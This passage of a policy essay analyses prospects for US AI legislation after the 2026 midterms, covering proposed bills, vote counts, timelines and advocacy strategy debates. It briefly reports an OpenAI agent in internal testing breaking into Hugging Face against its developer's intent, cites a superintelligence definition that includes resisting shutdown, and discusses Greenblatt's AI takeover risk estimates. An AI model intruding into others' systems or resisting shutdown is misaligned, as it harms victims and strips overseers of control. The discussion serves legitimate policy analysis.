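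Some candidates connected data centres with broader AI regulation. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, centred his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in the same state, wants to ban superintelligence. Any voters who supported either man because of electricity bills also helped elect someone who favours much broader rules.

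### What the new Congress could pass

Members have no shortage of proposals. The table lists five of the main ones, as Crowell & Moring and National Law Review describe them.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), with 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
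| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make developers liable when AI causes harm through acts that would be illegal for a person |
| Framework of six principles (not yet a bill) | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Set enforceable federal safety standards, with audits before release and mandatory incident reports |
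| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce the 2026 bills in January. Cantwell's framework may gain the most from the election, because she is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee and could turn it into a bill and schedule the hearings herself.

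The proposed ban on superintelligence defines it by criteria that include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without permission, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems. The definition is a problem because, depending on how the remaining criteria are interpreted, the ban might cover models close to those that companies already have.

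Democrats could not pass any of these with only their own votes. Ending Senate debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so a minority of senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, which is called a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The next table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote together.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
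|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

Democrats would need only four Republican senators, and on some proposals only three besides Josh Hawley, who has already co-written AI bills with Democrats. Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans to vote against their party's leader. Democrats may not all vote together. On the day after the election, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wanted to begin with a pause on advanced AI, while her colleague Jimmy Panetta, whom Leading the Future had supported, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

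Trump's signature therefore matters more than the fourth Republican senator. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). But he said on a podcast that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable on AI safety, because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

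Observers disagree about what legislation will follow. Hashim suspects that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. He argues that the defeat will embolden Republicans to oppose Trump and may lead Trump to replace the advisers who shaped his AI policy. The lawyers at National Law Review instead expect hearings and targeted measures, and think a comprehensive law may not pass without a major AI incident. They consider bipartisan bills, such as those on children's online safety and chip exports, most likely to pass.

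The lawyers' forecast seems more likely, because Hashim's requires several people to change their behaviour within months, including Trump, who has so far chosen voluntary measures each time. Sponsors could improve their chances by attaching AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, so that Trump would have to veto the whole package to stop them. Supporters of preemption tried the same route in 2025 and failed. According to National Law Review's forecast, preemption will become far less likely now, since Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

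### Waiting for 2028

Democrats could also send Trump bills that he is sure to veto, then campaign on them in 2028. NPR expects them to do this with much of their cost-of-living agenda. A new president would take office on January 20, 2029. If Congress then passed an AI law at the pace of California's SB 53, the law would take effect around the start of 2030, shortly after the three-year period in Christiano's warning ends.

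The cost of this delay depends on the timeline. In the earlier race between a law and a date, waiting two years before starting on a one-year law lowers its chance of coming first as follows:

| Median arrival | Start now | Start in two years |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 50% | 13% |
| In 3 years | 79% | 50% |
| In 10 years | 93% | 81% |
| In 24 years | 97% | 92% |

To make up for the wait, the chance of passing the law would have to be higher by a factor of 2^(2/*m*), where *m* is the median number of years until transformative AI. That factor is 4 for a median of one year, about 1.6 for three years and 1.06 for 24 years. If a bill has a 20% chance of becoming law under Trump, someone with a three-year median should prefer to wait only if its chance under the next president is above about 32%, and someone with a one-year median only if it is above 80%.

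Congress can try to pass a bill in 2027 and again in 2029, so the harder choice is what to put in the first one. A mild bill that Trump might sign could take effect in 2028, while a strict one would probably have to wait for his successor. A legislator who accepts the LEAP panel's median of 2050 has time to wait for the strict version. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the mild bill may be the only one that takes effect in time, but it is worth passing only if its rules are strong enough to matter.

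## The argument for much more political attention now

A law that is both early and strict would need many more members of Congress who are willing to fight for it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the think tank director who sorts policymakers by how seriously they take AI risk, wants advocates to go and persuade them. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made a similar case in 2025. Put together, their argument has five premises:

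1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Useful rules are already known, but governments have not adopted most of them.
3. What is missing is political will.
4. Attention from the public and from people in power creates political will.
5. Attention takes time to build, so the work has to start now.

Both men have done this work for a living, and Segerie tells readers to discount his opinion for that reason. A legislator could doubt some of the premises and still want AI to get more attention, since a law to prevent a disaster can be worth passing even if the disaster is unlikely.

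### Whether transformative AI is close

The best support for the first premise is the 2026 evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, especially METR's report on Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trends continue for another year or two. The premise is much weaker than his forecast. It is only that transformative AI *may* arrive soon, so a legislator who sees a one in four chance of that happening before 2030 should accept the premise.

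Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against giving AI policy much more political attention now. They distinguish better AI methods from products that use those methods and from the adoption of those products, which people often confuse. Adoption has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them, and a hospital today can't use a new AI system until it finds out whether the system is safe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he says that "we have work to do but we're on track", and he wants policymakers to improve society's resilience and help useful AI spread.

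A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that this argument does not apply to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The argument does imply that legislators have time to handle these harms one by one.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a gradual initial impact does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. That seems right. Also, while slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and factories, an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for anyone else. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face did not depend on wide adoption either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more useful for predicting when the economy will change than when frontier AI could become dangerous.

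Warnings that give a date also have a downside if they prove wrong. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied AI since 2017, says people around him have always thought AGI was two years off: "It's always two years away from being two years away" (quoted in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*). In 2023, some people who worried about extinction feared that their side had succeeded too early. If nothing terrible had happened by 2028, they reasoned, politicians who had spoken up would look silly just as the real danger began. Others replied, correctly so far, that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the concern baseless.

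### Anthropic's eighteen months

On October 31, 2024, a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* said, "Governments should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months." That period ended in April 2026.

The company worried about cyberattacks, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about AI systems causing harm by accident or on their own. It wanted a law requiring developers to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check that these were accurate. It also wanted incentives for better safety practices but was unsure how to create them. It preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it suggested the states as a backstop.

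The warning about hacking held up well. Anthropic announced Mythos, which was very good at finding security flaws, about three weeks before the period ended. The warning about biological weapons is harder to judge, because in June Amodei still wrote only that such risks "may soon follow".

Governments did part of what Anthropic asked. California and New York had enacted transparency laws by the deadline, and the Illinois legislature passed one a month late, but Congress passed nothing on frontier AI.

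There is little sign that the warning damaged Anthropic's credibility. White House officials met Amodei that same April, and in September members of Congress from both parties took a resigning Anthropic researcher very seriously. But the warning could hardly have been proven wrong, because it gave governments a deadline without predicting anything specific would happen by then. Anthropic also warned that the window for preventing risks was "closing fast", yet two months after the deadline Amodei was asking for stricter rules than before. If those rules can still work, the window had not closed, and legislators could reasonably treat the next such deadline as less firm than it sounds.

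This case gives little evidence of how much a plainly wrong prediction would harm the advocate who made it. Journalists reported Elon Musk's next forecast even after his prediction of AGI in 2025 was plainly wrong, but Musk is hardly a typical advocate. Segerie recommends that safety advocates publicly name specific events they expect, so that they get the credit if they are right. That credit would be worth having because they would also have to accept the blame if they were wrong.

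### Whether anyone knows what to do

Segerie argues that companies neglect precautions they already know about. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, but a company that copied every competitor's best practices would get 59%. Segerie also cites Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who thinks that doing "a list of 40 things", none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI. Shlegeris has become far more pessimistic about how much of the list companies will have the time or appetite to do.

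Green-Lowe proposes that before a company releases a model that cost a billion dollars, somebody other than its chief executive should have to review it, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, or an employee with legal whistleblower protection. He compares AI with cars that had no seat belts and children's pyjamas that caught fire. He expects companies to release models too early unless the law changes their incentives, because executives get most of the profit from an early release while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong.

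Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 counts against Green-Lowe's claim, made in 2025, that researchers had already done the work needed to justify regulation. Amodei says nobody knew in those years exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks that has changed, and he now wants rules modelled on those for aircraft, with compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The two now want fairly similar things and mainly disagree about when it became possible to ask for them.

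Legislators who agree on the kind of rule they want still have a lot of work to do before they have a workable text, as the EU's postponed high-risk duties showed. Green-Lowe writes that "the correct level of regulation today is not zero", which is easy to accept but doesn't help a committee choose among the five proposals already before Congress. Copying existing practice would not be enough either. By SaferAI's figures, a hypothetical company that adopted every company's best practice would still fall 41 points short. Segerie accepts that known precautions may not be enough to control superintelligence, but argues that applying them is how people would find out.

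So the second premise is about half right. Incident reporting, outside testing and whistleblower protections are ready to be written into law, and some states have begun to do this. But nobody has a tested rule for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's.

### What political will could buy

To show how much political will matters, Segerie borrows estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover under several levels of effort. In "Plan D", roughly today's situation, perhaps ten people at each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In "Plan A", countries make and enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down. After Segerie published his argument in July 2026, Greenblatt told him that he now expected a significantly smaller benefit, and Segerie updated the figures.

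| Estimate | Risk under Plan D | Risk under Plan A | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 7% | 38 points, or 84% of the risk |
| Revised, as Segerie reports it | 45% | 19% | 26 points, or 58% of the risk |

Greenblatt defined some terms differently the second time, so the rows are not strictly comparable. He also thinks the benefit depends a lot on how well governments carry out the plan. A nearly ideal version would roughly halve the 19%, bringing it close to the original 7%, so the revision seems to be largely about execution. Segerie replies that governments that care more will execute better. But determined governments also write bad laws, and a good law needs inspectors and tests, which political will does not provide.

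Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill humanity. Greenblatt's numbers are the judgement of one well-informed person. Segerie says the important point is that strong political will would greatly reduce the risk, not the exact figures. That is reasonable for deciding whether political will helps at all, but a legislator choosing between AI and another issue needs some idea of how much it would reduce the risk.

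The estimates also describe a step that no single legislature can take. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a version of Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Segerie notes that the scenario depends on the two countries reaching an agreement by 2029. That leaves little room for delay, since Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier. More attention in Washington could make an American president want such a deal, but China would still have to agree, and Greenblatt's figures don't include the probability that it would.

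Smaller steps are more realistic. Segerie thinks each increase in effort between Plan D and Plan A would reduce the risk somewhat, which is plausible. If so, a federal testing law, for example, would reduce it by some unknown fraction of those 26 points.

### Whose attention counts

Segerie cares mostly about 100 to 1,000 decision-makers and treats their beliefs as largely separate from public opinion. Several people who replied to him disagreed. One, a professional advocate and former corporate lobbyist, argued that American politicians respond to money and votes, and that AI safety groups will be outspent and so have to win support from voters.

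Research on other issues is mixed. Culpepper's work supports a public campaign, while Grossmann's finding that public priorities did not make policy change more likely counts against one. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites another study by Grossmann, in which nearly 300 interest groups got credit for specific American policy changes since 1945. If both findings are right, organised groups with a specific request influence policy more than general public worry does.

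The best objection to the fourth premise is that attention to AI can create the political will to do something else. In 2026, voters paid a lot of attention to data centres and got limits on them. Officials may also have heard the argument about powerful AI and rejected it. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, reported after a summit in Delhi that many people in global policy circles consider it slightly impolite to talk about AGI, because they see it as an American imperial idea. Segerie concludes that they need to hear about AGI from people who don't work for American companies. He may be right, in which case giving the same speakers more time would not help.

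### Why now

The main reason to start early is that Segerie's method of repeated contact from several independent people is slow. Few people are available to do it. Green-Lowe estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher.

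Attention does not automatically keep up with the technology. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) describes how AI improved enormously in 2025 while most users noticed less and less. Chatbots already answered everyday questions well enough, and the largest gains were in tools for programmers. A legislator who judges progress by asking a chatbot everyday questions could easily miss several years of it.

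Green-Lowe also answers three reasons for waiting: advocates aren't sure which policies would help, don't yet know how to campaign, and have too few experienced politicians on their side. He thinks money and flexibility can solve the recruitment problem, and that more academic research would do little about any of the three. His point about research is convincing for campaigning, which people mostly learn by doing.

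However, the events of September 2026 are hard to square with the claim that attention itself builds slowly. Jacob Coxon's resignation had dozens of members of Congress calling for action within a week. What they lacked was an agreed bill, along with colleagues who understood it. Those do take months or years to produce, and they are less likely to fade than public interest, which Downs expected to move on once people saw the costs. "Start now" is therefore better advice for drafting bills and building relationships with the new committee chairs than for a mass campaign that might peak long before a vote. (Waiting for a crisis has its own problems, and it works badly without this preparation.)

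### How much attention is "much more"

Advocates seldom say how much attention would be enough, but voters would not have to rank AI as their top issue. The House meets on roughly 300 days in a two-year Congress, so three full days of debate on AI would be 1% of the total. Time is scarcer for committee chairs, party leaders and the few staff who understand the subject, because everything else they handle has to wait.

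One way to compare issues is to multiply what is at stake by how much another hour of attention would change the chance of a good outcome. Neglected issues tend to do well on this measure, since the first hour spent on a subject usually achieves more than the thousandth. The cost of living affects nearly everyone, but Congress already talks about it constantly and has few quick ways to lower prices, so one more hearing would probably change little. Pandemic preparedness comes closer to AI on this measure. Covid killed more than a million Americans and specialists know many useful precautions, yet Congress let parts of its main preparedness law lapse in 2023.

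To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose extra attention in the new Congress made Plan A one percentage point more likely. On Greenblatt's revised figures, the risk of takeover would fall by 0.26 percentage points. If a takeover killed everyone in the United States (Greenblatt's figures don't assume this), that would save about 880,000 American lives on average. Now suppose the same attention instead made a road safety law one percentage point more likely, and that the law would prevent a tenth of the country's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths for ten years. That would save about 400 lives on average.

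AI would come out ahead of road safety even if the reduction in risk were 1,000 times smaller than Greenblatt thinks. But Plan A needs a treaty with China, so raising its chances by one point may be vastly harder than doing the same for a road safety law, which Congress can pass by itself. The comparison depends mostly on how far attention can change the outcome, which nobody has measured. If attention made the outcome worse, the enormous stakes would be a reason to avoid it.

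AI as a whole is also less neglected than when Green-Lowe counted advocates, since groups on both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Loss of control still gets a small share of the attention. Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance for exact phrases and reported that fewer than 1% mentioned existential risk. A reader had an AI model check every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then counted about nine that were explicitly about extinction or humanity losing power. Even 7% is low for a consultation on AI governance, though the exact-phrase search would have missed most of the submissions that raised these concerns.

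The loss from leaving AI to the next Congress depends on the timeline to transformative AI. The table shows how much the chance that a law comes before transformative AI rises, in percentage points, if legislators start now instead of in two years. It uses the earlier model, in which transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year.

| Median arrival | Law that takes 1.9 years | Law that takes 3.3 years |
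|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 20 points | 8 points |
| In 3 years | 24 points | 17 points |
| In 10 years | 11 points | 10 points |
| In 24 years | 5 points | 5 points |

Someone who accepts the LEAP panel's median of 2050 gains only about five points by acting in this Congress, and could reasonably give some of the time to pandemics. With a three-year median, the gain is three to five times as large. With a one-year median it shrinks again, because most laws would come too late no matter when legislators started. Very short timelines are therefore a poor reason to spend 2027 on a slow, elaborate statute, and a better reason to give attention to whatever the government can do quickly with its existing powers.

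### Extinction or everyday harms

People who want more attention for AI disagree about which concerns to raise first. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for campaigning organisations, advise against leading with the risk of extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, and expect public pressure on these issues to lead to laws that also reduce the larger risks.

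To test this, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

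The test is decent evidence about which of these 18 messages Americans like best, but weak evidence about what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as measuring what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only compared messages, and some message has to rank last even if they all work. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. A campaign that leads with jobs faces a further serious problem. In focus groups, people worried about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter, thinking it was up to them to retrain.

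A British trial from March 2026 provides stronger evidence. Social Change Lab, which studies protest and campaigning, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. More than a quarter signed a real petition. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction 14. Jobs did much worse than in the American survey, perhaps because the country or the method was different, but extinction came last in both.

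Warnings that AI could cause human extinction do not seem to reduce concern about its other harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms.

Segerie wants advocates to name the worst risks openly, at least to decision-makers. He argues that if officials adopt a rule without understanding the reason for it, nobody will defend it once it becomes inconvenient. He describes a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had called for limits on unacceptable AI risks. The final text named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading. Segerie's think tank declined to sign and sent its own submission. He admits that the think tank had also removed the page about risks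 from its website, which he now considers a mistake.

In *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. Ng has a stake in the industry, but his complaint has some merit. An advocate who fears extinction but talks only about water use, because that message tested better, is hiding the main reason for the campaign. If reporters noticed, officials would have good reason to distrust the next message.

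The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. The surveys tested messages on the general public, while the successes that supporters of blunt language cite, such as ControlAI's briefings in the British Parliament, came from private meetings with politicians. A campaign built on concrete messages about water or electricity may also win only a rule on those subjects, a weakness that neither survey could detect. Campaigners would still have to argue separately for testing frontier models.

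One reply to Segerie suggested starting with a harm people already dislike, such as racist output, and then explaining that companies couldn't reliably prevent it even if they wanted to. The attack on Hugging Face may now be a better example, because it had a real victim and involved an AI agent doing something its developer had not intended. Both message tests took place months before the attack, and the American one did not include hacking among its six themes. By October 2026, more Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking than of job losses or extinction.

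## The argument for keeping some AI policy out of the public fight

Campaigners can't choose what politicians do with the attention their message brings. Anton Leicht, who also warned against waiting for a crisis, would therefore keep the most delicate parts of AI policy out of the public eye for as long as possible. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once an aspect of AI becomes salient, its fate depends mostly on the economy and the public mood.

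### How attention costs precision

The argument starts from the premise that AI's effects are hard to trace. If AI speeds up drug discovery or makes offices more productive, people may notice the improvement without knowing how much of it AI caused. They will notice local layoffs much more easily. The largest risks may stay invisible until something goes badly wrong.

Voters rely on simple stories, some true and some false. Once people expect AI to take jobs, they will blame it for unemployment that has other causes. Politicians fit AI into whatever they already campaign on. Senator Bernie Sanders has fought large corporations for decades and now wants a pause, while Senator Josh Hawley, a longtime critic of big technology companies, attacks AI developers. Their success depends on how angry voters already are about their grievances and whether they accept AI as an explanation for them, so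 a bad inflation report could help an AI bill more than a new discovery about AI safety would.

Leicht accepts that public attention gives a policy political force, but nobody then controls the details, so very good and very bad results both become more likely. He grants that someone who thinks disaster is otherwise very likely might reasonably take that risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that a carefully negotiated bill would certainly help but has a 20% chance of passing, while one driven by public anger has a 50% chance. If a badly written law does nothing, the second bill is the better bet as long as it has more than a 40% chance of being well written. If a badly written law does as much harm as a good one does good, that chance must be above 70%.

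So a lot depends on whether a clumsy AI law is useless or harmful. On frontier AI, Leicht thinks it could easily be harmful. If a rule made it very hard to release a model, for example, companies might keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. (The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was in internal testing at the time.)

### Loud issues and quiet ones

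Leicht would still use public attention where it is unavoidable, or where nothing can happen without it. His main example is large-scale redistribution after AI job losses, which Congress would never agree to quietly. On this issue, he advises both sides to prepare proposals that politicians will find attractive later. People who want to help workers could persuade populists early on that a general rise in corporate taxes is as popular as a special tax on AI use and is better policy. Companies could admit that some people will lose their jobs, and could support generous but temporary welfare.

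Public attention also works well for blocking policies. Opponents of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, and they only had to agree that they opposed the ban.

Leicht thinks frontier safety and international treaties are different because a rule that is nearly right can be worse than no rule. He wants AI groups on both sides to use their political money to keep these subjects out of campaigns. He thinks this is fairly easy because politicians have little stake in a topic before they raise it. Negotiators could then compromise away from the public fight, and the threat of a populist backlash would give companies a reason to take part.

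### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that a popular movement would hurt even people who care only about safety. It came out in 2025, two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

A movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, because members can see a change of demands as betrayal. The campaign to take Britain out of the European Union had one such demand. It united people with very different motives, who could not easily have moved on to another cause together. But useful demands about AI change quickly. Leicht writes that if a movement had formed around rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, its main demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone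 can see whether deaths are falling, which isn't possible with the risk of extinction.

Neighbouring causes, such as hostility to big companies, can easily take over a movement that can't point to progress on its own goal. Politicians may also discount public support if they learn that wealthy donors organised it. Leicht thinks the Senate's 99 to 1 vote depended on senators believing that opposition to the ban was genuine. He prefers small groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with support for laws against AI-generated child abuse material.

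His worry about donors has some support. Humans First, a conservative group with roots in the Tea Party movement, organised protests against data centres in 2026. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, conservative outlets disowned it, and critics accused it of being a front for the left. But the accusation did not discredit the wider opposition to data centres, which won 40 of 41 local votes that November.

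Leicht's critics doubt that the safety field can get what it wants with experts alone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way to succeed. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes finding common ground with other movements on the concentration of power, and sending people to speak to unions and churches and at town halls. This would make other causes more likely to take over the movement, though supporters of the approach might not mind if the coalition shared enough of their aims.

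### The data centre moratorium bill

Leicht tests his argument on the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25, 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions. According to the text of the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, those laws would have to ensure that:

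- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent job losses;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- local communities can reject a data centre, and those that go ahead create union jobs.

Even then, the moratorium would end only if one of the new laws expressly ended it.

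The bill would also ban exports of computer hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. No country, including the United States, has such laws, so the ban would initially cover practically every foreign buyer. The bill would not limit what companies do with the data centres they already have, so a company with enough computing power could train a more dangerous model the day after the bill passed.

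The bill's critics included people who want strict AI rules. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim complained that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and offers no route to an international treaty. He quoted Nat Purser, who supports mandatory audits and called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag". Leicht called it "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". After the election, the economist Matt Hasan agreed in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) that AI companies should not pass their infrastructure costs on to households, but thought a national moratorium was a blunt and expensive way to prevent it.

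The sponsors' main defence of a moratorium is that it would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Supporters also point to its popularity. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats opposed new data centres in their communities. Hashim himself conceded that populism may be the only way to get the risk of extinction heard, since a strict law written by experts may be even less likely to pass.

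But Hashim also noticed that safety was a lesser priority in the coalition. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill, whereas Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, surveillance and electricity bills. Their press releases differed in the same way. In March, Sanders's office listed "the future of humanity" among the things the bill would protect. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, her office's summary listed "long-term economic and social stability" instead, although the bill itself, the US House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), kept the original phrase. One edited press release proves little, but it is the kind of drift that Leicht predicted.

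By the end of August neither version had moved beyond its first committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The midterms revived the idea, and Hawley called for a moratorium the following week. On November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes them mostly on energy prices and pollution. At least a dozen Democrats have taken up a narrower ban, covering only data centres on public land, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

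The bill will lapse when this Congress ends, but it has a better chance of a hearing in the next one. Common Dreams lists Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that received the bill, among the supporters of a moratorium. If Congress did pass something like the bill, it would most likely cover electricity and water but not federal approval of AI models.

### Barnett and Ngo

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave similar advice in late 2023 for a different reason. He pointed to President Biden's executive order, a British AI safety summit and hearings in Congress, all of which happened while AI had done little harm. Society was paying more attention to the danger than many people who feared AI had expected. Barnett concluded that substantial regulation would probably come anyway, so people should work on making it good. He gave a 60–90% chance that before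 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models.

Barnett was right about public attention to AI. His forecast has eight years left, but so far it has been too optimistic about the federal policy that attention would produce. Biden's executive order has been revoked, and Congress has not replaced it with a law on frontier AI. Several states have passed such laws, but with determined sponsors and help from advocacy groups, so they are little evidence of what would have happened without a push.

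Barnett used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 to show how a law can go wrong. It had strong support from both parties, and it made bypassing copy protection illegal even when the copying itself was legal. Some people argue that it discouraged useful research in cryptography. The example is awkward for Leicht because it shows that laws can be imprecise even when they get little public attention. Film and music companies lobbied hard for this one while most voters ignored it.

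Richard Ngo argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that AI safety groups tend to seek power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, place people in governments and companies, and hire those who share their concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell sincere efforts from selfish ones, so they resist both. The super PACs of 2026 fit well with Ngo's prediction that the struggle for power would get harder as AI became more important and people who are very good at winning power joined in.

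Ngo recommends more work to inform the public, because people are less likely to see that as a grab for power. His argument is nonetheless sometimes taken as a case against raising awareness. In *Richard Ngo's shortform*, he writes that public advocacy for strong rules can be valuable but that campaigning to "pause AI" risks a worse outcome. Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the 2024 essay. A later review appended to it argues that he underestimated how hard it would be to stop AI safety from dividing the parties once voters cared about it.

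### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

A public divided by party would make a federal law harder to pass, because Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. The best evidence that the parties' views have changed comes from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The table shows the percentage of Americans in Pew's surveys since 2021 who said AI's growing role in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

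| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

(Each party includes independents who lean towards it.)

Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, but Democrats are now more concerned than Republicans, a reversal of their earlier positions. The change came mainly from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed. That looks like people taking cues from their own side. Still, the seven-point gap in 2026 is only half the size of the gap in 2021, when Republicans were more concerned.

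Republicans and Democrats agree more on the goals of AI policy than on what to give up for them. Most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. A Politico poll in September found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries (Goddard 2026, in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

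Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling it, as Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.

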